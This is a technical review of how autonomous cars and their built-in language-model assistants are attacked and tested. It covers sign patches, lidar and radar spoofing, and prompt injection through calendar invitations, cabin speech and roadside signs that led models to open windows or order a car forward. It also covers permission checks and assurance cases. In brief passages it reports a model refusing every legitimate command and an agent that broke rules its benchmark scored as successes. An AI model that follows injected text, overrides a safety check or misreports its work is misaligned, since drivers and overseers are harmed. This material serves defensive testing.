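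The choice of metric still considerably changes how successful an attack appears. With full access to the model, RP2 hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but its estimated success against the system (SysHA) was 6.6%. It worked almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres. The hiding version of SIB worked in about three times as many frames as the appearing version, but its estimated success against the system was 45.1%, compared with 87.6% for the appearing version.

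The car park test may also have made the cars seem more resistant to hiding attacks than they would be on an ordinary street, where they drive faster and have less time to detect a sign. If a car can detect a sign from 30 metres and needs one second to store it, it has about 13 chances to do so at 5 mph but only about two at 30 mph. An attack that works 90% of the time at each chance would hide the sign in 24% of approaches at 5 mph and 79% at 30 mph.

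Memory also cannot explain all of the results. All six attacks on C1 failed even though it has no such memory, and C2, the only car that the attacks defeated, does have it. Differences between the substitute models and the cars' own models probably explain much of the rest.

A later study of fake signs fits the prediction. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to design pictures that look like graffiti or an advertising logo to people but like a traffic sign to a model. An attacker could put such a picture on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van without touching a real sign. Without access to the cars' recognition models, the researchers fooled the sign recognition of two production car brands in 97% of attempts. In a separate evaluation on a research platform,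 every fake stop sign triggered an unnecessary emergency stop. The two studies share some researchers, so a test by an unrelated team would be valuable.

A carmaker with a limited budget should therefore test fake signs at least as thoroughly as hidden ones. A defence against hiding only has to restore detection at one moment, while a defence against fake signs has to work at every moment. A system could require several consistent detections before it stores a sign, which would make faking harder but would also give the system fewer chances to register a real sign.

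### Do several sensors protect one another?

Lidar and radar don't help a car read signs, because they measure distance and movement and cannot reliably detect what is printed. Wang and colleagues found no evidence in manuals or on websites that the brands they tested combine the camera with other sources to read signs. But several sensors can detect obstacles such as pedestrians and other cars, so an attacker may have to deceive more than one of them.

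Attackers can disturb a camera with sound or radio waves as well as with printed patterns. *AD²* (2026) describes one attack in which sound interferes with the image stabiliser and blurs the picture, and another in which electromagnetic interference adds coloured stripes.

A lidar measures distance by timing how long a laser pulse takes to return. An attacker can fire pulses timed to look like echoes from an object. The timing must be precise, because an error of ten billionths of a second moves the false point by 1.5 metres. Radar sends radio signals of changing frequency, and an attacker who imitates them can create a phantom obstacle, hide a real vehicle or falsify its speed. Reflective objects, such as boards wrapped in metal foil, can cause false radar readings without any electronics.

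According to the survey by Khan and colleagues, attackers can usually fool a camera without inside knowledge of its model, while most attacks on lidar and radar assume full knowledge of the target and require special equipment. An ordinary criminal is therefore more likely to use signs and stickers against cameras, while a well-funded one is more likely to attack lidar or radar signals.

The protection that several sensors give depends on the rule that combines their outputs. For example, a car might have three sensors, each of which an attacker can deceive half of the time, independently of the others.

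| The car brakes if a pedestrian appears to | Chance of hiding a real pedestrian | Chance of faking one |
|---|---|---|
| At least one sensor | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| At least two sensors | 50% | 50% |
| All three sensors | 87.5% | 12.5% |

A rule that makes it harder to hide a real object also makes it easier to fake one, as memory does. Requiring two of the three sensors to agree is a reasonable compromise, and it stops an attacker who can deceive only the camera. But it lowers the chance that an attack on all three succeeds only if each sensor is hard to deceive. If the attacker has a 20% chance of deceiving each sensor, the rule lowers the overall chance to about 10%. If the chance per sensor is 80%, the rule raises the overall chance to about 90%.

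Many cars combine sensor data differently. In early fusion, the software merges low-level data from the sensors before one model looks for objects in it. No sensor has a separate vote, so a strong false signal from one of them may dominate the result. Only seven of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed tested attacks on combined sensors, and in some of these, manipulating just one sensor disrupted the combined result. Khan and colleagues criticise researchers who recommend adding sensors as a defence against their own attacks without testing whether this would work.

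Khan and colleagues tested a coordinated attack by inserting the image of a pedestrian into recorded camera data and a matching cluster of points into the lidar data. The detection model reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real but more distant car in the same scene. The test shows that a model can detect an object that isn't there when false camera and lidar data match, but not that anyone could produce such data on a road. The attacker would have to synchronise a laser projection and false lidar signals to within about 10 to 50 milliseconds, from up to 100 metres away. Car cameras also filter out most infrared light, so a projection invisible to people would need a much more powerful laser.

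It is unclear how much the false camera image contributed to Khan and colleagues' result. They used a model called PointPillars, which they describe elsewhere in the survey as a method for processing lidar data, and they report no comparison with a forgery in only one sensor.

On this evidence, using several sensors makes an attack harder, especially for someone with only a printer. A carmaker that relies on several sensors for security should still test the combined system against forged input to one sensor and to several at once.

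### Attacks on whole driving systems

Several teams went beyond perception in 2026 and attacked systems that choose the car's path. In addition to the three studies already mentioned, *Off the Rails* (2026) tests patches against end-to-end planners, and *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a full-size Audi Q8. None of the five studies shows a physical attack taking control of a full-size car.

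| Study | What the attacker changes | Tested only in simulation or on recorded data? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | A screen on the back of the car in front | No, also on a small model car | In the simulator, 34 of 39 journeys ended at the attacker's destination |
| Ju and colleagues | The paintwork of another vehicle | Yes | Hard braking in 55% to 62% of new scenes |
| Zeng and colleagues | The digital camera image | Yes | The system completed 17% of its routes on average, compared with 100% without an attack |
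| *Off the Rails* | A patch in the scene | Yes | Dangerously short times to collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8% for one planner |
| Mohan and colleagues | Numbers passed to the path-planning model | No, but the model did not control the car | The predicted path ended up to about 8 metres off |

Sun and colleagues show how an attack can persist over a whole journey. Before the attack, they prepare a set of patches that make a vehicle turn by different amounts. The attacker then drives in front of the victim's car and displays one patch on a screen facing it. A rear-facing camera monitors the car's response, and if the car turns too little, the program switches to a stronger patch. The car continues to obey traffic rules, so a passenger in an unfamiliar city might not notice the attack. However, the attacker must stay directly in front long enough to redirect the car. SimLingo, one of the driving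 models the team defeated, contains a language model, so text in the scene might also mislead it.

Ju and colleagues use an unchanging pattern. Because the angle between the victim car and the painted vehicle changes slightly from frame to frame, the vehicle's apparent position shifts a little further each time. The tracking software registers this as the vehicle cutting in, and the planner brakes. The paper highlights a success rate of up to 87.5%, but this comes from only eight scenes involving vans, which the researchers used both to design and to test the pattern. The 55% to 62% in the table is a better guide to how often the attack works, because it comes from scenes they had not used in the design.

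Zeng and colleagues altered one camera frame in ten, in ways that people would find hard to see. Each altered image took almost seven seconds to compute, so the attack could be run in a simulator that can wait but could not be run live on a moving car. An attacker would also need access to the image after the camera had captured it. The researchers suggest printing the patterns in advance as physical patches but did not test this.

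The results also show that a single measure can mislead. A competing attack reduced route completion to zero, the worst possible score, because the car never moved. It also hit nothing. Under the researchers' own attack, the car got further but often left the road and had 1.5 collisions on average. Test reports should therefore describe what the car did as well as how often it failed.

The Audi study involved a real car, but the researchers altered data inside the system and put nothing in front of the sensors, so the results are easy to overrate. The data was a list of 97 numbers describing the car's own motion, the lane and the ten nearest road users. Each number could change by at most 0.05 in its own unit, which is five centimetres for a distance in metres. The models were highly accurate without the attack, so the errors of up to 8 metres show that small changes inside the system can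 have large effects. An attacker would first have to break into the car's software to exploit this. Some of the changes would also be impossible to cause from outside, such as adding 0.05 to the code that marks an object as a car or a pedestrian.

### Datasets, simulators, tracks and roads

Only 15 of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues surveyed include a real-world test. The others lack one mostly for practical reasons, as a comparison of the usual test settings shows.

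| Setting | Realism | Cost | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded dataset | Real images, but the car's decisions cannot change what happens next | Low | Exact |
| Simulator | The car reacts, but sensors, light and weather are simplified | Low to moderate | Exact or close to it |
| Test track | Real car, real sensors and printed patterns, but little traffic and often low speed | High | Fair, since light and weather change |
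| Public road | Real traffic and weather | Very high, with a danger to other people | Poor |

Simulators are weakest where an attack depends on physics. According to Khan and colleagues, common simulators cannot represent how a laser overloads a camera, how fog weakens the beam, or how a lidar processes the timing of a false pulse. Even printed patterns lose some of their effect outside the simulator. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports success rates of 66% to 73% for a camouflage pattern on a 1:18 model car, lower than in the simulator, and attributes the drop mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes. Testing on a small model car avoids the cost of a track but doesn't show how a full-size car would behave at speed.

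Testing on real cars is slow. Wang and colleagues needed more than two hours per car to test 14 signs three times each, because someone had to change the sign and drive back to the start every time. They estimated that thirty runs per sign would have taken at least ten hours, and the light would have changed completely, making the test less consistent. No other vehicles were present, and the team made sure that nobody could see the altered signs from a public road.

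A sensible test programme would use inexpensive tests to search for attacks and expensive ones to confirm them. A carmaker could try thousands of patterns on recorded images, run the most damaging few hundred in a simulator with the full driving software, and take perhaps a dozen to a track. It should also take a few patterns to the track that failed in the simulator. If some of them work on the real car, simulator testing is wrongly ruling out attacks.

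### What certified robustness proves

Certified robustness replaces trial and error with a mathematical proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer.

The best-known method is randomised smoothing, which takes the model's most common answer over many noisy copies of an image. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the model gives its most common answer on a share p of the noisy copies, where p is more than half. No change to the image smaller than

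R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can then alter the combined answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values. In practice, the software estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of statistical confidence.

The certificate fits a sticker poorly because it covers faint changes spread over the whole image, and a sticker makes a strong change in one place. If each colour value runs from 0 to 1, with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the limit R is about 1.16. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, which is a change of size √3, or about 1.73, and already exceeds the limit. A sticker that covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes every value by 0.5 makes a change of size about 43, which is 37 times the limit.

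Other certificates assume a patch of limited width that can have any content. In one design, the model classifies the image from one narrow vertical strip at a time, and each result counts as one vote. If the image is 224 pixels wide and a 19-pixel-wide strip starts at every position, a patch 32 pixels wide touches 50 of the 224 strips. In the worst case, the patch moves 50 votes from the right answer to a wrong one, so it can't change an answer that leads by more than 100 votes.

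This is a much better match for a sticker, but the sticker takes up more of the image as the car approaches. At half the distance it is 64 pixels wide, and the necessary lead rises to more than 164 votes. At a quarter of the distance the lead would have to exceed 292 votes, which is impossible because there are only 224. The software could avoid this by cutting out the sign and scaling it to a fixed size, but another model would first have to find the sign, and the certificate does not cover that model. The certificate also does not protect against a fake sign, where the attacker's pattern fills the whole cut-out area.

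Even a valid certificate proves only that the model's answer stays the same, so if the model misreads an unaltered speed limit sign, the certificate guarantees that it will keep misreading it. Running many copies of each frame through the model is also a heavy load for a car's computer. Certificates may be more useful during development, when engineers could compare a model's certified limits before and after retraining. A sharp drop would be a good reason to repeat the physical tests, though unchanged limits would not justify skipping them.

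## How are built-in language models tested?

Words alone can mislead a language model, so an attacker may not need to alter an image or forge a sensor signal. Testers hide instructions in the material a built-in model reads, a technique called prompt injection, and check whether the product does something its owner did not ask for. Such attacks have worked on home devices and on a small robot car. There seems to be no published test of prompt injection on a production car, although several carmakers already sell assistants based on language models.

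### From a calendar entry to a window motor

According to *Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants* (Stappen, Turan and colleagues, 2026), BMW's built-in assistant uses Amazon's Alexa model, Volkswagen's uses ChatGPT and Mercedes-Benz's uses Google's Gemini. Such assistants can already operate the climate control, windows and lights, use outside services such as restaurant booking, and learn a driver's preferences. *DriveSafe* (2026) adds Tesla's Grok to these examples and warns that malicious passengers could mislead such assistants.

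Vision-language models, which read images as well as text, can affect the driving itself. In the research system DriveLM, the model answers a series of questions about the camera image, such as whether there is a pedestrian, and then chooses an action.

An attack on a voice assistant might begin with a calendar invitation from a stranger. When the driver later asks about the day's appointments, the assistant's software fetches the calendar entries and adds them to the model's context, which is all the text the model processes at once, including the maker's instructions and the driver's question. If the model follows an instruction in the invitation, it produces a tool call, a structured request to a function such as the one that opens a window. Ordinary software then passes the request to the ECU that runs the window motor.

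Stappen and colleagues distinguish the path by which malicious text reaches the model from the trigger that makes the model read it. Testers have to reproduce both, because a planted calendar entry has no effect if nobody asks about the calendar. Malicious text can also come from an authenticated sender. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which lets assistants exchange messages with other companies' AI agents, authenticates the sender but not the content. If someone hacks a genuine booking service, the car's model may treat the service's messages as if they came from the driver.

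### Why testers measure difficulty

Makers can label a calendar entry as data, but the label is only more text in the same context. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites research on the inner workings of language models which found that models treat injected text written in the user's style as user text, even inside markers for tool results. Google says prompt injection through outside material is not the kind of problem that can be solved once and then left alone.

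Testers measure how often an attack succeeds, how many attempts it takes and what the product does after an attack succeeds. The number of attempts matters because an attacker can send many messages with little effort. If a prompt injection works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

### A test plan

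Testers can begin by listing everything the model reads and every tool it can call. They then write down outcomes that must never happen, as in this illustrative plan for a car.

| Input | Who can put text or speech there | Forbidden outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Speech in the cabin | Passengers, the radio, a phone on speaker | The doors unlock while the car is moving |
| Messages and calendar | Anyone who has the driver's address | A window opens that the driver did not ask to open |
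| Outside services | The service, or someone who has hacked it | The destination changes without the driver's consent |
| Stored memory | Anyone whose text the assistant saved earlier | The car sends its location to a stranger |
| Road signs and billboards | Anyone with a printer | The car drives towards an obstacle |

Makers might not treat speech as an untrusted input because the driver uses it too. In *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026), researchers overlaid malicious speech on ordinary requests to AI agents that process audio. In one smart-home example, the user wanted more air conditioning, but the agent called the tool that switches off the burglar alarm.

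The testers next run a fixed set of known attacks, which takes little effort to run and repeat after each update. Then they run adaptive attacks, in which a person or another language model studies each failure and rewrites the injection. They should count an attempt as a success only if the device carries out the forbidden action, and record the model's tool calls separately. Suppose 200 attempts produce 40 forbidden tool calls but the window opens only twice. The attack success rate is 20% at the model level and 1% at the system level, and engineers know that other software stopped 38 of the calls. The testers also need to include ordinary requests, since an assistant that refuses everything would pass every attack test.

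### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Damianakis and Psounis compared the two kinds of attack on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as banking and travel booking. Each scenario combines a legitimate request with an attacker's goal, and a program checks whether the agent achieved that goal. Their own attacker, AutoPI, works from a catalogue of 34 injection techniques. It can try each in turn or keep refining one attack that is already strong. They also ran Climbing the Hill, an attacker that other researchers had trained in advance.

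| Attack | Scenarios broken on Qwen3.6-35B | Techniques that worked on Qwen3.6-35B | Scenarios broken on Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10.4% | 5 of 34 | 4.1% |
| AutoPI, trying every technique | 42.9% | 31 of 34 | 6.2% |
| AutoPI, refining one attack | 68.2% | 20 of 34 | 6.2% |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 of 34 | 5.2% |

The fixed attack had one attempt per scenario and the adaptive ones had dozens or hundreds, so part of the gap comes from the extra attempts. But Climbing the Hill broke 42.6% of the scenarios on its first attempt, four times as many as the fixed attack. On Haiku 5.5, the difference is between four and six scenarios out of 97, which is too small to show that adapting helps. The Haiku 5.5 results do show that some current models resist these attacks far better than others.

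The success rate alone can also mislead. Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many Qwen scenarios as AutoPI's sweep through the catalogue, but more than 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. A maker that trained its assistant on those attacks might leave it open to an instruction in another language or inside fiction. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study in which training on attacks built mostly from two templates raised the success rate of a different family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. They also report that Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios but only 36% when the attacker had to use one technique, so the general attacker had evidently missed a weak point.

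A test report should therefore include the techniques tried and the number of attempts as well as the success rate. These rates do not predict how often a car would follow a stranger's instructions, because the attacker knew the user's task and could read the agent's response after each failure, and none of the scenarios involved a physical device.

### Calendar invitations that opened windows

The best evidence from a product in public use comes from *Invitation Is All You Need!*, which demonstrates 14 attack scenarios on Google's Gemini assistants. The researchers used their own accounts and homes. For the attacks on home devices, they put an instruction in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked about upcoming meetings, the title entered the model's context. The instruction was to wait until the user made an ordinary polite reply and then call the Google Home tool. The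 researchers opened windows, switched on a boiler and controlled the lights. An attacker would have needed only the victim's email address.

Because of the delay, a tester who checked only the assistant's answer about the meetings would have missed the attack. A defence that blocks device commands only while the assistant is reading outside text could miss it too, so the software has to keep a record that the conversation contains such text.

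Nassi, Cohen and Yair reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Their website reproduces Google's full statement, in which the company says it extended user confirmations to device control, added a classifier to filter out malicious instructions, and improved its detection of suspicious links. Google says it then reran the original attacks with numerous variations, which is a better test than replaying the originals alone, but it gives no success rates. It also calls the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working.

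*Invitation Is All You Need!* estimates that a set of recommended defences would lower the risk from critical to medium for the windows, and from high to low for the boiler and lights. These estimates rest on a judgement of how much effort an attacker would then need, rather than on the results of new attacks.

These results do not apply directly to a car, even one whose assistant uses Gemini, because the carmaker chooses the tools, permissions and confirmations. Stappen and colleagues analyse threats to in-car assistants but do not test a production vehicle. They note that drivers have less attention for the assistant and may confirm requests they would otherwise question. A carmaker that relies on confirmations should therefore test them with people in a driving simulator and count how often drivers approve an action they never requested.

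### Models that help to drive

An attack on a vision-language model can use readable words, whereas the patterns that hide a stop sign from a detector need not mean anything to a person. For *CHAI* (2025), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues searched for the wording, colours and placement of signs that would make a model choose the attacker's command. With GPT-4o as the model in DriveLM, the signs worked in about 82% of images, including images the researchers had not used to design them.

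They then printed signs for a small robot car with another vehicle blocking its way. GPT-4o gave the command to go in 88% of cases with the sign on the other vehicle and in 92.5% with the sign beside the route, compared with 4% without a sign. In one case, its answer mentioned a possible collision but still included the command to proceed. For InternVL, a smaller model, the rates with a sign were 54% and 42%, but it also gave the wrong command in 17% of cases without one. These rates appear to count commands given in response to photographs from the robot's camera, so they are closer to model-level results than to a crash count.

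The researchers also found that the same word on a sign could fail in plain colours and succeed in different ones. A carmaker that tested one fixed sign could easily miss this weakness. GPT-4o is no longer a current model, but *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that attacks on another small ground vehicle succeeded more than 80% of the time, even though the attacker had no access to the model or knowledge of its task.

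*RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested models that write out the car's future path as text. It applied each of 11 kinds of disturbance, from fog to malicious prompts, to 5,689 frames of recorded driving data from 250 scenarios. Under malicious prompts, the four systems without a special defence produced no usable path in 12% to 51% of frames.

The usual measures concealed this failure. RoboDriveVLM, the researchers' own system, had an average collision rate of 0.14% on clean data and only 0.10% under attack, because frames without a usable path dropped out of the average. To correct for this, Liao and colleagues calculate

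score = (collision rate under attack / clean collision rate) × (1 + unusable outputs / all outputs).

RoboDriveVLM scored 101%, where 100% means no change, even though more than half of its outputs were unusable. Testers should report unusable outputs separately and find out what the car does when it receives no path, because braking gently is very different from continuing on an old path.

A defence that briefly adapts the model to the current conditions reduced RoboDriveVLM's unusable outputs from 2,916 to 32. The adaptation used 32 samples from the test itself, and the researchers did not test the defence against an attacker who could respond to it. They also rebuilt the two rival language-model systems from published descriptions, so the comparison is weak evidence about commercial systems. One of the rebuilt systems, OpenEMMA, failed on 2,919 frames when the added text was only confusing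 conversation in the cabin, so its failures under attack may partly reflect a tendency to fail even without an attack.

An attack on a language model can work by altering its input data, without giving it an instruction. In *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats*, Wang and Liu (2025) trained Llama 2 to predict a car's path and lane changes from a written description of highway traffic. Their attack program tried changing one number about one neighbouring vehicle, such as its speed, by up to 10%, and kept the changes that made the prediction worse.

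The attack raised the average error in predicted position four seconds ahead from 0.70 to 0.90 metres, or 29%. The F1 score for lane changes, which combines missed and false predictions, fell from 92 to 81. Random changes of the same size had no clear effect, so the model would have passed a test that used random noise. A smaller version of Llama 2 scored lower than the larger one without an attack (87 against 92), but almost as high under attack (80 against 81). Makers that choose between models using only clean data could overlook this.

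The study used 1,000 highway samples and a model from 2023, and did not involve a vehicle. The program measured its progress against the car's true future path, which a real attacker would not know. It also needed dozens of queries for a scene that would change within seconds. Engineers would need to check whether the reported speeds and distances are consistent with other sensors, because a filter for malicious instructions would not help against this attack.

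### A better model or a separate check

Makers can train a model to resist prompt injection. Google (2025) reports that training on adversarial data significantly improved Gemini 2.5's defences. The appropriate test is a broad set of adaptive attacks, repeated for each new version of the model. According to SecurityWeek, adapting the attacks raised their success rate against defences for the previous version, Gemini 2.0, in 16 of 24 cases.

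Makers can also put a permission check between the model and the device. This is ordinary software that allows or blocks each tool call based on facts such as the car's speed and who is speaking. Afroze, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Action*, tested whether language models could make these decisions themselves. They wrote 202 scenarios and asked each model to choose among seven responses, including executing the command, refusing it and asking for confirmation.

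The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, agreed with the researchers' answer in 89.1% of scenarios. Each of the three commercial models executed two or three of the 161 commands that should not have been executed immediately. The test involved no attacks and gave the models accurate information about the speaker and the vehicle. An error rate of 1% to 2% under these conditions is too high for a door lock, which supports the researchers' call for a separate enforcement layer. A small model, Llama 3.2, made no such errors when given general safety guidance, but only by also refusing all 41 legitimate commands.

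*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) describes a layer of this kind built for a simulated car. A language model translates the maker's written policy into rules, and code applies them to each proposed action. For example, if the assistant wants to switch on the air conditioning, the code reads the window positions and requires the assistant to close any window more than 20% open. With 25 further checks, the system completed 16 of 30 tasks in all three attempts, compared with 15 for the baseline. It worked best where code could look up a fact and worst where the assistant had to judge whether to ask the user a question. Each turn took 19.2 seconds instead of 3.2, which is a long wait for a driver.

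The test involved no attacker, and two of the system's design choices would be risky if there were one. The system skips any check that crashes, so that a faulty check cannot block a good command. If a check that protects a door lock crashes, the system should block the command instead. The system also accepts any identifier, such as a destination code, that appeared in an earlier tool result, which might contain text from an attacker.

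Testers can examine a permission check without the language model. They assume that an attacker controls the model and send forbidden tool calls straight to the check. An assistant with 20 tools, four kinds of speaker, two authentication states, five vehicle states and an optional confirmation has 20 × 4 × 2 × 5 × 2 = 1,600 combinations, and a computer can try them all. Testers also need to vary the values in each call and look for ways around the check, such as another app that can operate the windows directly. The results remain valid when developers retrain the model, as long as the tools, the check and the information it relies on stay the same.

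A permission check still allows harmful actions that look normal. In *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (2025), researchers tampered with the memory of a simulated vehicle's assistant by adding a false note about a minor fault. Across eight scenarios, target speeds fell from 80–90 km/h to 30–60 km/h. The safety check approved the lower speeds because they were within the car's physical limits, although driving at 30 km/h in fast traffic can be dangerous.

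For windows, locks and alarms, makers should rely mainly on the permission check and treat the model's resistance as an additional defence. Relying on a permission check is harder for a model that helps to drive, because the command to go is usually correct and so a fixed list can't forbid it. Such a car needs a separate system that detects obstacles and can brake regardless of what the language model outputs, and testers should attack the two systems together.

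## How do test results become an argument that a product is secure enough?

An assurance case organises test results into an argument that a product is secure enough, in a form that an outsider can check. Without one, a carmaker can have thousands of test results and still be unable to say whether a car is secure enough to sell, because the results come from different teams, apply to different software versions, and differ in how much they prove.

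Each case begins with a claim about the product. The claim is usually too broad to test, so engineers divide it into narrower claims until a test, a review or a calculation can support each one. In the argument, they explain why the narrower claims together justify the broad one. They also state the assumptions on which the case depends, such as the software version and what the attacker can do.

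Engineers call a reason for doubt a defeater. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which only weaken the grounds for believing it. A tester who opens a car's doors with a printed sign rebuts the claim that signs cannot open them. If the maker discovers that its testers used last year's software, the claim may still be true, but their results no longer support it.

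### The cybersecurity case

ISO/SAE 21434 requires carmakers to produce a security assurance case, which the industry calls a cybersecurity case. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (Mohamad, 2023) found 13 regulations, standards and guides in the main car markets that require or suggest such a case. The case must show that the product is "acceptably secure", and the maker must define what that means, because regulations and company policies set different levels.

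Mohamad developed CASCADE, a method that starts from the assets in the threat analysis and also requires evidence that the case itself is of good quality. Security experts at a large carmaker judged that it would fit their development process. Mohamad also studied how companies manage security evidence, and found that individual teams mostly produced it without a company-wide framework. The difficulties were more organisational than technical. This could be a particular problem for products that contain AI, because one team may train the model, another write the permission check and a third test the door locks.

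### A small argument about roadside text

Suppose a car's assistant receives images from the front camera so that it can answer questions about the surroundings, and can also send requests to unlock the doors. An attacker puts up a sign at a junction with words designed to trigger such a request. The maker wants to claim that no roadside text can make the assistant unlock the car. In this design, a permission check allows the request only if the driver presses a button.

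| Part of the argument | Narrower claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Text in the camera image never leads the model to request an unlock | Adaptive attacks with printed signs | The testers may have missed the wording that works |
| Route | Every unlock request from the assistant passes through the check | Design review, and a penetration test that tries to bypass the check | There may be a route that nobody listed |
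| Check | The check refuses every request without a button press | Tests of every combination of inputs | The check may behave differently when a signal is missing |
| Button | Only a person in the car can produce the button signal | Forged messages on a test bench | An intruder may reach the internal network |
| Version | The cars on sale contain what the testers tested | Signed software records | An update may change one part |

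The claims about the route, the check, the button and the version are enough to support the main claim even if an attacker fully controls the model. This matters because the claim about the model has the weakest evidence. If the maker removed the check, the whole argument would depend on the attack tests.

With the check in place, the weakest part of the argument is the claim that the assistant has no other route to the locks. Engineers can review only the routes they know about, and the assistant might also be able to reach the locks through the phone app's cloud service. The maker should therefore give the penetration testers time to look for other routes instead of using it all to test more signs.

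A defeater can also show that the claim needs rewording. The sign might lead the assistant to ask, "Unlock the doors for the toll inspection?", and a distracted driver might press the button. The doors would unlock even though the check worked as designed. The maker could narrow its claim to cover only unlocking without the driver's approval, or add simulator tests of driver confirmations to the evidence.

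What the button approves also matters. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares approving a tool with approving an exact request. In one example, a user approves an email reply, but the approval covers any use of the email tool, so an injected instruction makes the tool send private data instead. In the car, a driver's approval to open the boot should not also cover whatever unlock request comes next.

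### How much do failed attacks prove?

Suppose the testers show the car 300 signs and the model never requests an unlock. If the attack has a true success rate of p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true rate were above the bound, a result with no successes would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

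| Trials without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

In the traffic sign study on four production cars, the researchers tried each combination three times, so even a combination that failed every time could have a true success rate above one half. One success in 300 trials would raise the upper bound on the success rate from 1.0% to about 1.6%. Even 1% may be too high for something as common as a road sign. If 100,000 cars pass the sign in a day, that rate would allow up to 1,000 unlock requests. The maker would need about three million trials without a success to lower the bound to one in a million.

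The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) analyses 456 recorded runs of a phone company's customer service agent, with four attempts at each of 114 tasks. The agent never broke one of the rules. Treating all the runs as independent gives an upper bound of 0.66%, but attempts at the same task resemble each other, and counting only the tasks gives 2.6%. Similarly, showing ten signs 30 times each may provide little more evidence than ten independent trials, for which the bound is 26%.

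The bound also applies only to the exact rule that the testers checked. Huang's agent always followed a rule to check a customer's data usage before selling more data. In one run it checked, told the customer there was plenty left, and sold the extra data anyway. Likewise, a car's assistant could pass every test of whether a sign makes it unlock the doors, but still open a window in response to the same sign.

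### Why the bound fails against an attacker

Suppose there are 10,000 possible wordings for the sign, and one works every time while the others never work. If the testers choose 300 at random, they have a 97% chance of missing the one that works. They would then report a success rate below 1%, which is correct because the average over all wordings is 0.01%. But an attacker who finds that wording and prints it on the sign will succeed every time.

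More random trials help little, since a real attacker can also vary the colours, the layout and the language. Adaptive attacks provide better evidence because they search for the worst input. But each attempt then depends on earlier ones, so the testers can no longer use the formula. They should instead describe the effort, for example that two specialists with full access to the model searched for 20 days without finding a sign that worked. Singh (2026) shows mathematically in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that no amount of testing before approval can limit an attacker who stays inactive until the product is certified.

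A permission check supports a stronger kind of claim. In Huang's data, the phone company's rules forbade the agent to restore a line once it had seen that the contract had ended. The agent broke this rule in 30 of the 32 runs where it applied. The benchmark scored 22 of those 30 as successes because it measured only the outcome. Huang then applied a check to the recorded requests, and it rejected all 30. If the check is built into a system, the rule holds in every run, provided that every relevant request goes through the check and the check uses the same information as the system does when it acts. These conditions are much the same as the route and check claims in the unlocking argument, and testers can examine them without guessing what an attacker will write.

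Dongol proves, with a computer checking each step, that some designs prevent injected instructions from causing any additional leak of information. In the main result, before the agent first reads untrusted text, the software permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could use. Withdrawing the tools later leaves a gap in which an attack can succeed. The proof assumes, among other things, that each injection causes only one tool call.

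A carmaker could use the design, but it could not rely on the proof in its argument about unlocking. The camera picks up text almost from the start of a journey, so the assistant could not unlock the doors for the rest of the trip, even when the driver wanted it to. Dongol's proof also covers only leaks, not actions such as unlocking, and only agents that fix their plan before reading untrusted text.

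### A language model in a car's safety argument

In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), Feakins, Habli and other researchers at the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover tried to build an assurance case for a language model that helps to control a car. They used Talk2Drive, an open-source system that transcribes the driver's speech, uses a language model to choose a command, and sends it to the vehicle. Their argument addresses the danger that the car steers too late, with one branch for slow responses and one for value misalignment, which here means that the model's behaviour does not match what people intend.

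The researchers tested four models on 30 spoken commands, using a laptop and no real car. The fastest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, took 1.8 seconds on average from speech to command. Gemini 3 Flash Preview took up to 105 seconds. The models chose the same command as a simple keyword rule in only 57% to 70% of cases, but the rule itself was sometimes questionable. For example, it mapped "Please speed up" to a change to the left lane. Developers have since released newer models, so the response times are out of date. The researchers acknowledge that 30 commands are far too few to estimate how often a model fails. They wanted to find out whether such failures could occur at all.

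Feakins and colleagues marked where the argument was still incomplete. ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment. It suggests methods such as adversarial testing and written instructions to the model, but the researchers found little evidence that these work in a safety-critical vehicle function. It was also unclear how a separate safety monitor for the model would operate. ISO 21448 gave them a basis for a response-time requirement, but most of the models they tested were too slow to meet it.

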